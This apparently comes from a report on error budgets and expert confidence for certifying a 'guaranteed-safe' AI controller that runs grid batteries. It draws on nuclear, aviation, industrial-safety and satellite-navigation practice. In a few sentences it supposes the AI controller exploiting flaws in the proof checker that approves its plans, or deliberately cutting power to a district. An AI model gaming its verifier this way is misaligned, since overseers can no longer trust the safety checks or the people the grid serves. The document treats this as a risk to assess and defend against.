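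After an alarm, the engineers may have to redo much of the testing, because records from before the shift describe a different grid. They can keep the evidence that the change didn't affect, such as the proof for the battery equations or the records of sunshine. But they have the least data on demand right after a new depot opens, which is when they most need a new bound. They might reissue the certificate for a wider range of demand, with the batteries held fuller, and narrow the range as records accumulate. Each attempt to certify a new version also needs its own allowance for a misleading test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* requires this allowance for its guarantee, but otherwise permits any number of changes to the model or its thresholds.

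## Expert confidence when there is no failure frequency

Some of the doubts in the battery controller's budget have no failure frequency. They concern whether the proof checker is sound for this certificate, whether the specification covers every kind of harmful outage, and whether the demand model has the right form. Someone who knows the evidence has to give a credence for each, and the engineers have to decide how much to trust it.

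### The cost of 1% doubt

British regulators had this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs the system to act. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. A review then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis.

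In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some people reasoned roughly that if we are fairly confident of a failure probability of one in 10,000, we can claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. They worked out when this step is valid.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and can't say anything more. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts the whole of 1 − x exactly at y, and the whole of x at certain failure. Her probability of a failure on the next demand is then

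(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

An expert with 1% doubt in an argument that the failure probability is at most 0.001 can use 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099 as a safe upper limit, because no set of beliefs that fits her statement gives a higher result. This limit is about eleven times the 0.001 in the argument.

A stronger argument hardly helps if the expert's doubt about it stays the same. With 1% doubt, even a proof that failure is impossible only supports a claimed failure probability of 0.01. To claim 0.001 from an argument for 0.0001, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in that argument. Bishop and colleagues conclude that the rule is too conservative to be useful when the expert has only prior belief to rely on.

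The budget's earlier total, F + u, is the same rule without the small product, and it is just as strict for the grid. Suppose an engineer assigns a 0.5% probability that the checker is unsound, 1% that a requirement is missing and 1% that the demand model has the wrong form. Many people would call her confident. By Adams's theorem, her total doubt can be as high as 2.5%, which is 25 times the budget before counting any of the frequencies.

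### Limiting the harm when the argument is wrong

The rule assumes that a wrong argument makes harm certain. As with a false certificate earlier, a limit h on the probability of harm in that case lowers the bound, here to

(1 − x) × y + x × h

With h at 5%, the bound in the earlier example falls from 0.01099 to 0.00099 + 0.0005 = 0.00149. That is still above the controller's budget, but a stronger argument can now lower it substantially. If the engineers can argue for 0.0005 instead of 0.001, with the same 1% doubt, the bound drops by about a third, to 0.000995.

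The engineers can't get the 5% from the argument itself, because the figure is for the case where the argument fails. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. This would give estimates of both x and h. Guaranteed-safe AI is too new to have such a record. Showing with 95% confidence that h is at most 5% would take at least 59 outage-free periods of operation, all under certificates that later turned out to be wrong.

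They also mention layers of defence. On the grid, separate hardware might reserve a third of the batteries' charge so that the controller can't use it. The engineers could search old records for shortfalls larger than this reserve. The reserve would help if the checker was unsound or the demand model was poor, but not if a waterworks' pumps stop because the controller deliberately cuts off its district for a minute at a time.

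A third source is a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one failed. In his slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and that the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer could also show that no model is worse than 1 in 10,000, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Strigini observes that safety analyses often contain material for such backup claims. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right.

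A backup claim needs evidence that doesn't depend on the main argument. If the engineers use the main argument's demand model to show that the reserve is large enough, a mistake in that model defeats both claims.

### Clean operation

Successful operation reduces the bound surprisingly fast. After even one demand without a failure, the expert can no longer believe that a wrong argument means certain failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculated the most pessimistic beliefs that remain after n clean demands. For an argument that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the bounds are:

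| Clean demands | 90% initial confidence | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

The bound falls because a very high failure rate would probably have caused a failure by now, and a low one adds little risk. The worst case is a rate of about 1 in n + 1.

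For the battery controller, a whole deployment period can count as one demand. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that the probability of a harmful outage is at most 0.0008 per period. Her bound for the first period is 0.0108, and it falls to 0.001 after about 20 periods without a harmful outage, which take a little over two years at one plan per hour. Until then, the controller exceeds its budget unless something else limits the harm, such as dispatchers who can overrule it.

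Twenty periods is far fewer than the 5,000 that an engineer with a uniform prior needed for the world model alone. Twenty are enough here because of the initial 99% confidence. Twenty clean periods can't distinguish a risk of 0.0008 from one of 0.008, so if the engineer had no good reason for her 99%, the new bound is no better founded than the old one. The calculation also assumes that people notice every failure and that future periods resemble past ones, so it can't cover deployment shift.

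### Flawed arguments about very small risks

The same reasoning has more dramatic consequences when the claimed risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the reader needs

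P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for that figure is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

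Ord and colleagues collect evidence that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. None of these rates comes from formal certificates, so they show only that people doing serious work make mistakes far more often than once in a billion.

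A safety analysis for the RHIC, a particle collider in the United States, put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at no more than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was estimating. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning: observers would see a surviving Earth whether or not such events were common, so its survival was weaker evidence than the physicists had assumed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but it depends on a further model that could also be wrong.

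Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. A calculation error would correspond to an unsound verifier, and an inadequate theory or model to a world-model error. They have no category for specification errors because the outcome they assess, the destruction of the Earth, can be recognised without a formal definition.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. This holds for arbitrary risks, but almost any probability is higher than one in a billion, so doubt about such a small estimate pushes it up. Critics also say that no argument could pass this test, because every argument might be flawed. However, adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them fail. A later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) used three arguments in this way. It argued that black holes would decay,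 that any that did not decay would be unable to lose their charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

A third worry is that the argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, that anyone could block any activity by claiming a large enough harm, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Finally, the argument applies to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they are right still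 raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

These replies seem right about the direction of the correction. Its size is much less certain, because the value used for the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument was illustrative, and they admit that we have very little idea what that probability is for the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster there. The argument is a good reason to reject that figure as an overall probability, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

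The battery engineers are in a better position because grids have a record of past outages. If a certificate turns out to be worthless, the engineers can fall back on the outage rate they would have estimated without it. Suppose human dispatchers cause a harmful outage in 1% of periods. A 1% chance that the certificate is worthless then adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the probability of a harmful outage in each period. But this assumes that an AI controller with a faulty certificate does no worse than the dispatchers, and a controller that exploits the fault could do much worse.

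### The probability of perfection

Experts may find it easier to say that a program might have no faults than that its failure rate is below one in 10 million. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. He judges failure against the critical claims in the system's safety case, because the software's written specification may contain mistakes. A simple, thoroughly examined program has some chance of being perfect, and further verification can raise that chance. A perfect proof checker would never accept a false proof.

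Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show how much an expert's belief that the system may have no faults can lower the bound. In the table above, 99% initial confidence and 50 clean demands gave a bound of 0.000573. If the expert assigns 90 of those 99 percentage points to a system with no faults, the bound is 0.000118, and after 1,000 clean demands it is 0.000032. Without this belief, the bound could never fall below 0.0005.

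The idea is even more useful for a system with two safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which presumably has faults, and a channel B so simple that it may be perfect. Either can bring the system to a safe state. Engineers can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect, because the system never fails if B is perfect, and an imperfect B at worst fails every time A does. They normally can't multiply the failure rates of two channels, since both may fail in the same difficult situations.

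For the grid, A could be the controller and B the verifier, because an outage requires the controller to propose a bad plan and the verifier to accept it. If the controller proposes at least one bad plan in 1% of periods, and there is a 2% chance that the verifier is imperfect, the bound is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. A 2% doubt about the verifier is far more believable than the 0.02% doubt that its line in the budget would otherwise require.

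The gain depends on the controller rarely proposing bad plans. If its search for the cheapest plan exploits the verifier's mistakes, it may submit a bad plan in nearly every period, and the bound returns to about 2%.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, who helped develop the method, make the main criticism of it in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. They point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels won't be independent. For example, an engineer might think it equally likely that grid control is easier or harder than it looks. If it is easier, A fails in 0.2% of periods and B has a 0.4% chance of being imperfect. If it is harder, the figures are 1.8% and 3.6%. The averages are still 1% and 2%, which multiply to 0.0002, but the correct bound is the average of the products for the two cases, 0.000328.

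The probability of perfection is also hard to estimate. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Suppose 50 comparable checkers had all been perfect. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next one is imperfect would be 1 in 52, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.0002 would take about 5,000 perfect checkers. Nobody can observe that a checker is perfect, because one that has never been caught accepting a false proof may still have a soundness bug, and such bugs can stay hidden for years.

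### Evidence on confidence estimates

A well-calibrated expert is right about 99% of the time when she says she is 99% sure. To show with 95% confidence that she is right at least 99% of the time, she would need 299 correct claims in a row. A budget share of 0.0002 requires 99.98% confidence, and she would need about 15,000 correct claims in a row to confirm that. At one claim a week, this would take about 290 years. Bishop and colleagues say it is well known that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions, which is where such a share lies.

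Sizewell B is mildly encouraging. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported the figure of one in 1,000 that the regulators had accepted on other evidence. But this was one judgement, about a risk five times as large as a budget share.

Researchers have also proposed methods that calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed it slightly to see whether the answer remained plausible. For nine of the twelve, they found a case in which it didn't. Two of the others had no published example they could replicate, and the last one's example wasn't suitable for this test.

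In one case, a system was safe if engineers had removed two hazards and the list of hazards was complete. Lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. A battery engineer using this method could be almost sure that the specification had omitted something and still calculate a reassuring level of confidence in safety.

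Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When they judged the same step again, their answers typically changed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the method's results differed from the students' by about as much. In the other assessment, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 of them agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway note that these opinions don't show whether the method works. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such methods to approve a critical system.

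Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the implausible results come from applying probability to arguments that are already unsound. They would assign probabilities only after reviewers had judged every claim true and resolved every known objection. An argument with 0.01% confidence in its hazard list would fail that review. For versions that pass, their method multiplies confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, so the result responds more strongly to changes in confidence in the list.

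This answers the extreme counterexamples, but an error budget needs finer distinctions. Reviewers would accept a claim as true at either 99.8% or 99.98% confidence, but only the second fits a budget share of 0.0002. Engineers can't tell from the review which level of confidence they have.

The same paper affects the one attempt described so far to apply these methods to frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues combined the parts of their cyber-misuse case by multiplying confidences and by adding doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both calculations, no longer recommend them for general use, because both always give low confidence in the top-level claim and mostly ignore how the argument is structured. For example, two different kinds of evidence for one claim should make people more confident in it, but both calculations count the second kind as another thing that could be wrong. Bloomfield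 and Rushby still consider the calculations right for some steps. The grid budget looks like such a step, since the bound fails if any one of its premises is false.

Barrett and colleagues warn that their result holds for a chain of independent claims that must all be true, and that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better. They also tried to make the individual estimates more reproducible by using language models in place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, where panelists give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. A developer can rerun such a panel and publish its reasoning, which is an advantage over a private meeting. But models with similar training may share blind spots, so the panel could reproduce the same wrong answer every time.

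Barrett and colleagues' work doesn't supply shares for an error budget either. The 99.3% per component is a requirement, not an estimate of how reliable any component is, and the components don't correspond to the lines of the grid budget. They knew of no standard guidelines for how frontier developers should assess confidence. They found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought trying to obtain them improved the safety case.

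### Rough numbers and false precision

People who favour numbers argue that going without them is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. An engineer who writes that the specification is "very probably complete" invites the same confusion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that leaving doubt out of a calculation deprives decision makers of a basic check for errors.

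Others worry that a number looks more reliable than the guess behind it. Graydon and Holloway fear that apparent rigour will lead decision makers to trust "superficially plausible nonsense", a phrase they take from earlier critics. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this happens. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on a related project, takes a middle position in which assessors use numerical doubts to find the weak parts of an argument but not to decide whether to accept it. Some certified industries go further and refuse to put numbers on certain errors.

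How precise an estimate must be depends on what the engineers want it to show. Suppose three of them put the chance of a missing requirement at 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. If a missing requirement could make harm certain, all three figures exceed the whole budget of 0.001, so the engineers can conclude that they need further protection even though they disagree by a factor of ten. To show that the line meets its share of 0.0002, they would have to distinguish a credence of 0.0002 from one of 0.0004, and nothing in the evidence on expert judgement suggests that anyone can.

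A limit on harm makes the engineers' disagreement matter less. With h at 5%, their three credences add 0.00015, 0.0005 and 0.0015, so only the most optimistic engineer's figure is within the share. If h is below about 0.7%, all three figures are. Unlike the credences, h is a frequency, and the engineers may be able to test it. If they installed backup batteries at the waterworks, the hospitals and other critical sites, about 1,300 trial interruptions without harm would support a limit of 0.7%, including an allowance for a misleading test. They would still have to judge whether the trials resemble the interruptions that an incomplete specification would permit.

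## What certified industries number and what they do not

Airliners, chemical plants and navigation satellites all have numerical safety targets, although engineers can't measure every cause of failure in those systems either. Over decades, regulators have settled on different ways to handle the causes engineers can't measure.

### One in a billion flight hours

In civil aviation, a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains where the figure came from. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft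 systems caused 10% of them. It therefore limited all such faults together to one in 10 million. Checking every hazard against a joint limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

0.000001 × 10% / 100 = 0.000000001

This is the union bound with an equal split, as in the provisional budget for the batteries. But the figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met its limit, the total would be three times what the authority intended. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because data on component failures aren't precise enough for exact estimates.

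The limit applies only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors, such as a pump that wears out. The FAA defines a mistake in the requirements, design or code as an error, not a failure, although it can cause failures, and engineers don't assign it a probability. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilots' mistakes. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine a probability, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

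The FAA accepts development assurance for errors in complex systems, which means planned work to find and correct mistakes. This work must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, including checks on the requirements themselves. DO-178C covers software and sets 71 objectives at its strictest level and 26 at the least strict level that has any. At the strictest level, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a passage of DO-178C stating that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so engineers who meet every objective still have no number to enter in the safety calculation.

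Aviation rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Regulators disagreed about how far this rule extends to a single design error that affects several supposedly independent parts. Daniels and Tudor report that the European regulator refused to rely on development assurance alone to prevent a total loss of flight controls. Experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities then worked out a common position in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. Manufacturers have to reduce the number of errors and design the aircraft to tolerate a remaining error, for instance by using dissimilar computers or independent monitors.

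To show this tolerance, a manufacturer looks for every place where one error could lead to a catastrophe, adds protection where feasible and justifies whatever exposure is left. The Certification Management Team calls the assessment "inherently subjective". For the battery controller, the equivalent would be a budget line with a written justification instead of a number.

### The 1993 limits on testing

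Two papers published in 1993 support the refusal to give software a failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose permitted probability of failure is between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails no more than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

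They also examined two ways to shorten the test. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers fix bugs, but these models still require far too much testing. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version for 300,000 hours would then be enough. But the engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, and measuring such a rare joint failure directly would again take billions of hours.

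Daniels and Tudor recount that in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable, on average, than a single version. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

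*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes achieving a reliability target from demonstrating that it has been achieved. Demonstration is more often the obstacle. A program may be as safe as the regulator requires without anyone being able to show it beforehand. *Design for Validation* quotes a British regulator who admitted that his authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

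Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disagrees in part. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that they can in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. He worries that engineers who merely follow a standard will then miss opportunities to reduce risk. This is a fair warning for the battery engineers. Their limit of 0.001 per period is about one in a million per hour at one plan per hour, which is a thousand times looser than the limit for one catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft, so some tests that are impractical in aviation might be feasible for them.

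### Shares for sensors, logic and actuators

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry. A typical system has a sensor, a logic unit and an actuator. On the grid, this could be a relay that measures the temperature of a power line, compares it with a limit and, if the line is too hot, opens a breaker to disconnect the batteries. The protection fails if any of the three parts fails, so engineers add up the parts' failure probabilities.

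Suppose the relay may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 occasions when the grid needs it. A common rule of thumb gives 35% of the total to the sensor, 15% to the logic and 50% to the actuator, so the breaker's share is 0.0005. If a component develops a hidden fault λ times per year and technicians test it every T years, it has been broken for half the interval on average when they find the fault. The probability that it is broken at a random moment is therefore about

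λ × T / 2

A breaker that fails once in 1,000 years and is tested yearly gives 0.001 × 1 / 2 = 0.0005, exactly its share. Testing it every six months would halve the figure.

This calculation suits parts that wear out at a known rate, because each test finds the faults that have appeared since the last one. A bug in the relay's program is present from the start, and a yearly test that missed it once will miss it again. For such systematic faults, IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques that get stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, much as aviation does.

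Unlike DO-178C, however, IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing of software. An annex gives the amount of failure-free operation that would qualify existing software for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce these figures for systems in continuous use:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
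| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

The battery controller's total limit lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Daniels and Tudor object that these figures assume a constant chance of failure, which software often doesn't have. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each wouldn't have exposed the bug unless someone happened to test them on 29 February. The example is a good argument against treating all hours of operation as equivalent. It is a weaker argument against testing on a representative sample of conditions, though engineers would need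 to know which conditions to include.

### A reserve for faults that the receiver does not monitor

An aircraft that navigates by satellite needs to know when its position is wrong. Advanced RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring) is a method in which the receiver compares signals from several satellites and calculates a limit on its own position error. The dangerous event is an error larger than this limit without a warning. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), whose reference algorithm describes the method, allow a total probability of one in 10 million per approach to a runway. They split it very unequally, because height matters most during an approach:

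| Part of the budget | Probability per approach |
|---|---|
| Vertical error | 98 in a billion |
| Horizontal error | 2 in a billion |
| Total | 100 in a billion |
| Maximum within this total for faults the receiver doesn't monitor | 80 in a billion |

The large allowance for unmonitored faults keeps the calculation manageable. With 20 satellites, there are about a million combinations of faulty and working ones, too many for the receiver to check. It starts with the case of no faults, then adds single faults, pairs and so on, taking the most likely first within each group. It stops when the probability of everything left over is at most 80 in a billion. The probabilities of all combinations add up to 1, so the receiver can find the remaining probability by subtraction.

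For example, suppose each of ten satellites independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault. Once the receiver monitors for a fault in each individual satellite, the remaining probability, that two or more have faults at once, is about 4.5 in a billion, and the receiver doesn't need to monitor any combinations. If each satellite's fault probability were 1 in 10,000, the remaining probability would be 450 in a billion, and the receiver would also have to monitor 38 of the 45 possible pairs.

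The receiver allows for the most harmful size of error from each fault it monitors, and counts the full probability of faults it doesn't monitor as if harm were certain. If the resulting limit on the position error exceeds 35 metres vertically or 40 metres horizontally, the aircraft can't use that type of approach.

The subgroup calls its values preliminary. For horizontal navigation, it lowers the maximum for unmonitored faults to 40 in a billion per hour, out of a total of 100 in a billion. The standard for horizontal Advanced RAIM was still a draft when *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) described the standard's tests.

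These tests avoid much of the difficulty that Butler and Finelli identified. Testing a limit of one in 10 million per hour directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours. Blanch and colleagues instead put a fault into every trial and count how often the receiver misses it. The probability of harm is then the probability of a fault multiplied by the probability of missing it. With their figures for satellite faults, the limit rises to about 83 missed faults per million trials, and about 380,000 trials are enough. A receiver at the limit should miss about 32 faults and one twice as bad about 63, so they set the passing threshold at 45. The probability of rejecting the first receiver is then about 1%, as is the probability of passing the second.

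The battery engineers could use the same method for a known kind of change. Suppose a large charging depot connects in 1% of periods, and the engineers have reserved 0.0001 for outages that it causes. They need to show that the controller causes an outage in at most 1% of periods with a new depot. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 simulations of such periods, all without an outage, compared with 30,000 if depots appear at random. The engineers still have to trust the simulator and the 1% estimate.

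However, the reserve for unmonitored faults may not cover unknown ones. The receiver can keep the remainder below 80 in a billion only because it has a list of possible faults and a probability for each. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019) stresses that these probabilities must describe the satellites' true behaviour conservatively. The remainder doesn't include kinds of fault that nobody put on the list.

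### Proven planning and statistical perception

Automated driving has a closer relative of guaranteed-safe AI. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines safe driving with formal rules and proves that a car following them won't cause a crash, provided the model's assumptions hold. One rule requires a car to keep at least this distance from the car in front:

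v × t + a × t² / 2 + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes t seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with t = 1, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8, the required distance is 77 metres. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4, it needs 103 metres, so it can crash at 77 metres even though the proof for that distance is still valid.

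This is a world-model error, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast based a 2019 criticism on it. Road friction, slopes and brakes vary so much that worst-case values could make the car keep impractically long distances, and in some situations the model can't guarantee safety at all. In 2022 IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions that such models should include about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but it doesn't specify their values.

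RSS also has a specification gap by design, because it defines safety in terms of blame. A crash that another driver causes breaks none of the car's rules, even if it kills the passengers. A grid specification that forbade only outages the controller was to blame for would have the same gap.

The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is. Mobileye's researchers treat perception errors statistically, with a target of about one per billion hours. To avoid a billion hours of testing, they propose a majority vote among three sensing systems. If each system makes a dangerous error in 1 hour out of 100,000 and the errors are independent, at least two err at the same time in about 3 hours out of 10 billion. Each system then needs only on the order of 100,000 hours of testing.

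Mobileye's researchers allow for some dependence between the systems, but their calculation works only if that dependence is limited. Suppose two systems both have trouble with fog, so that one errs in 1 of every 1,000 hours in which the other does. They then err together once in every 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate. Different sensors, such as cameras and radar, are probably less alike than programs written to the same requirements, but Butler and Finelli's objection that someone has to measure the joint failures still applies.

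### Number, reserve or process

Engineers in these industries either give a cause of failure a number, set aside a share of the total for it, or require a process and leave it out of the arithmetic. The battery engineers could try each practice on all four errors outside the proof:

| Error | Number | Reserve | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model error | Failure rates for breakers and batteries; measured forecast errors | Rare combinations of listed equipment faults | Independent review of the demand model |
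| Specification gap | Would need records of harm under comparable rules | Would need a limit on harm that nobody has listed | Checks that the requirements are complete |
| Verifier unsoundness | The designed error of a statistical verifier | Would need a limit on the chance of an undiscovered bug | Strict development rules and a dissimilar second checker |
| Deployment shift | How often known changes occur | Listed changes that the monitor doesn't cover | A new assessment after each change |

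The satellite reserve works because the receiver can calculate what it has left out. When engineers can't measure an error, such as a specification gap, setting aside 0.0002 for it doesn't make it that small. The reserve is then only an expert's credence, and is as hard to check as any other.

Requiring a process for some errors avoids making up a number for them, but the total then leaves those errors out. The FAA says its probability values are not goals or expectations for accident rates. If the battery engineers followed aviation and left the specification gap and verifier unsoundness out of the total, the other three lines would add up to 0.0006. The engineers couldn't claim that the probability of a harmful outage was at most 0.001, and they would be wrong to use the freed 0.0004 to allow a less accurate demand model.

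Aviation has a simpler precaution against deployment shift. Engineers usually assign probability 1 to the aircraft encountering any specific condition it is designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility. The battery engineers could likewise require every plan to be safe on the coldest evening in the specification. They would not then need to estimate how often such evenings occur, although a change outside the specification would remain a problem.

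The analogy is weakest on service records. Concorde's regulators started from an observed accident rate. The FAA keeps the resulting figures because experience has shown that aircraft designed with them, and with the rules on single failures, are acceptably safe. That experience also supports development assurance, even though nobody can convert development assurance into a failure rate. Earlier forms of satellite integrity monitoring have guided hundreds of thousands of aircraft since the mid-1990s. Guaranteed-safe AI has no comparable history, so a process copied from aviation would lack evidence that it works for AI. Some of the process wouldn't transfer at all. Testing each condition in a decision makes sense for hand-written code, but a neural network has few explicit decisions to test.

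The battery controller's looser target would at least take less time to support with operating data. If a thousand similar grids ran for four months without a harmful outage, they would complete about 3,000 periods, enough to support a total of 0.001 with 95% confidence. This again assumes that the grids are roughly independent and the controller doesn't change, and the public would bear the risk while the data was being collected. For new systems without adequate data, the FAA advises a more conservative analysis or design, which manufacturers can later relax using service data, for example by lengthening inspection intervals. The battery engineers could likewise keep the batteries fuller from the first day, not only after an alarm.
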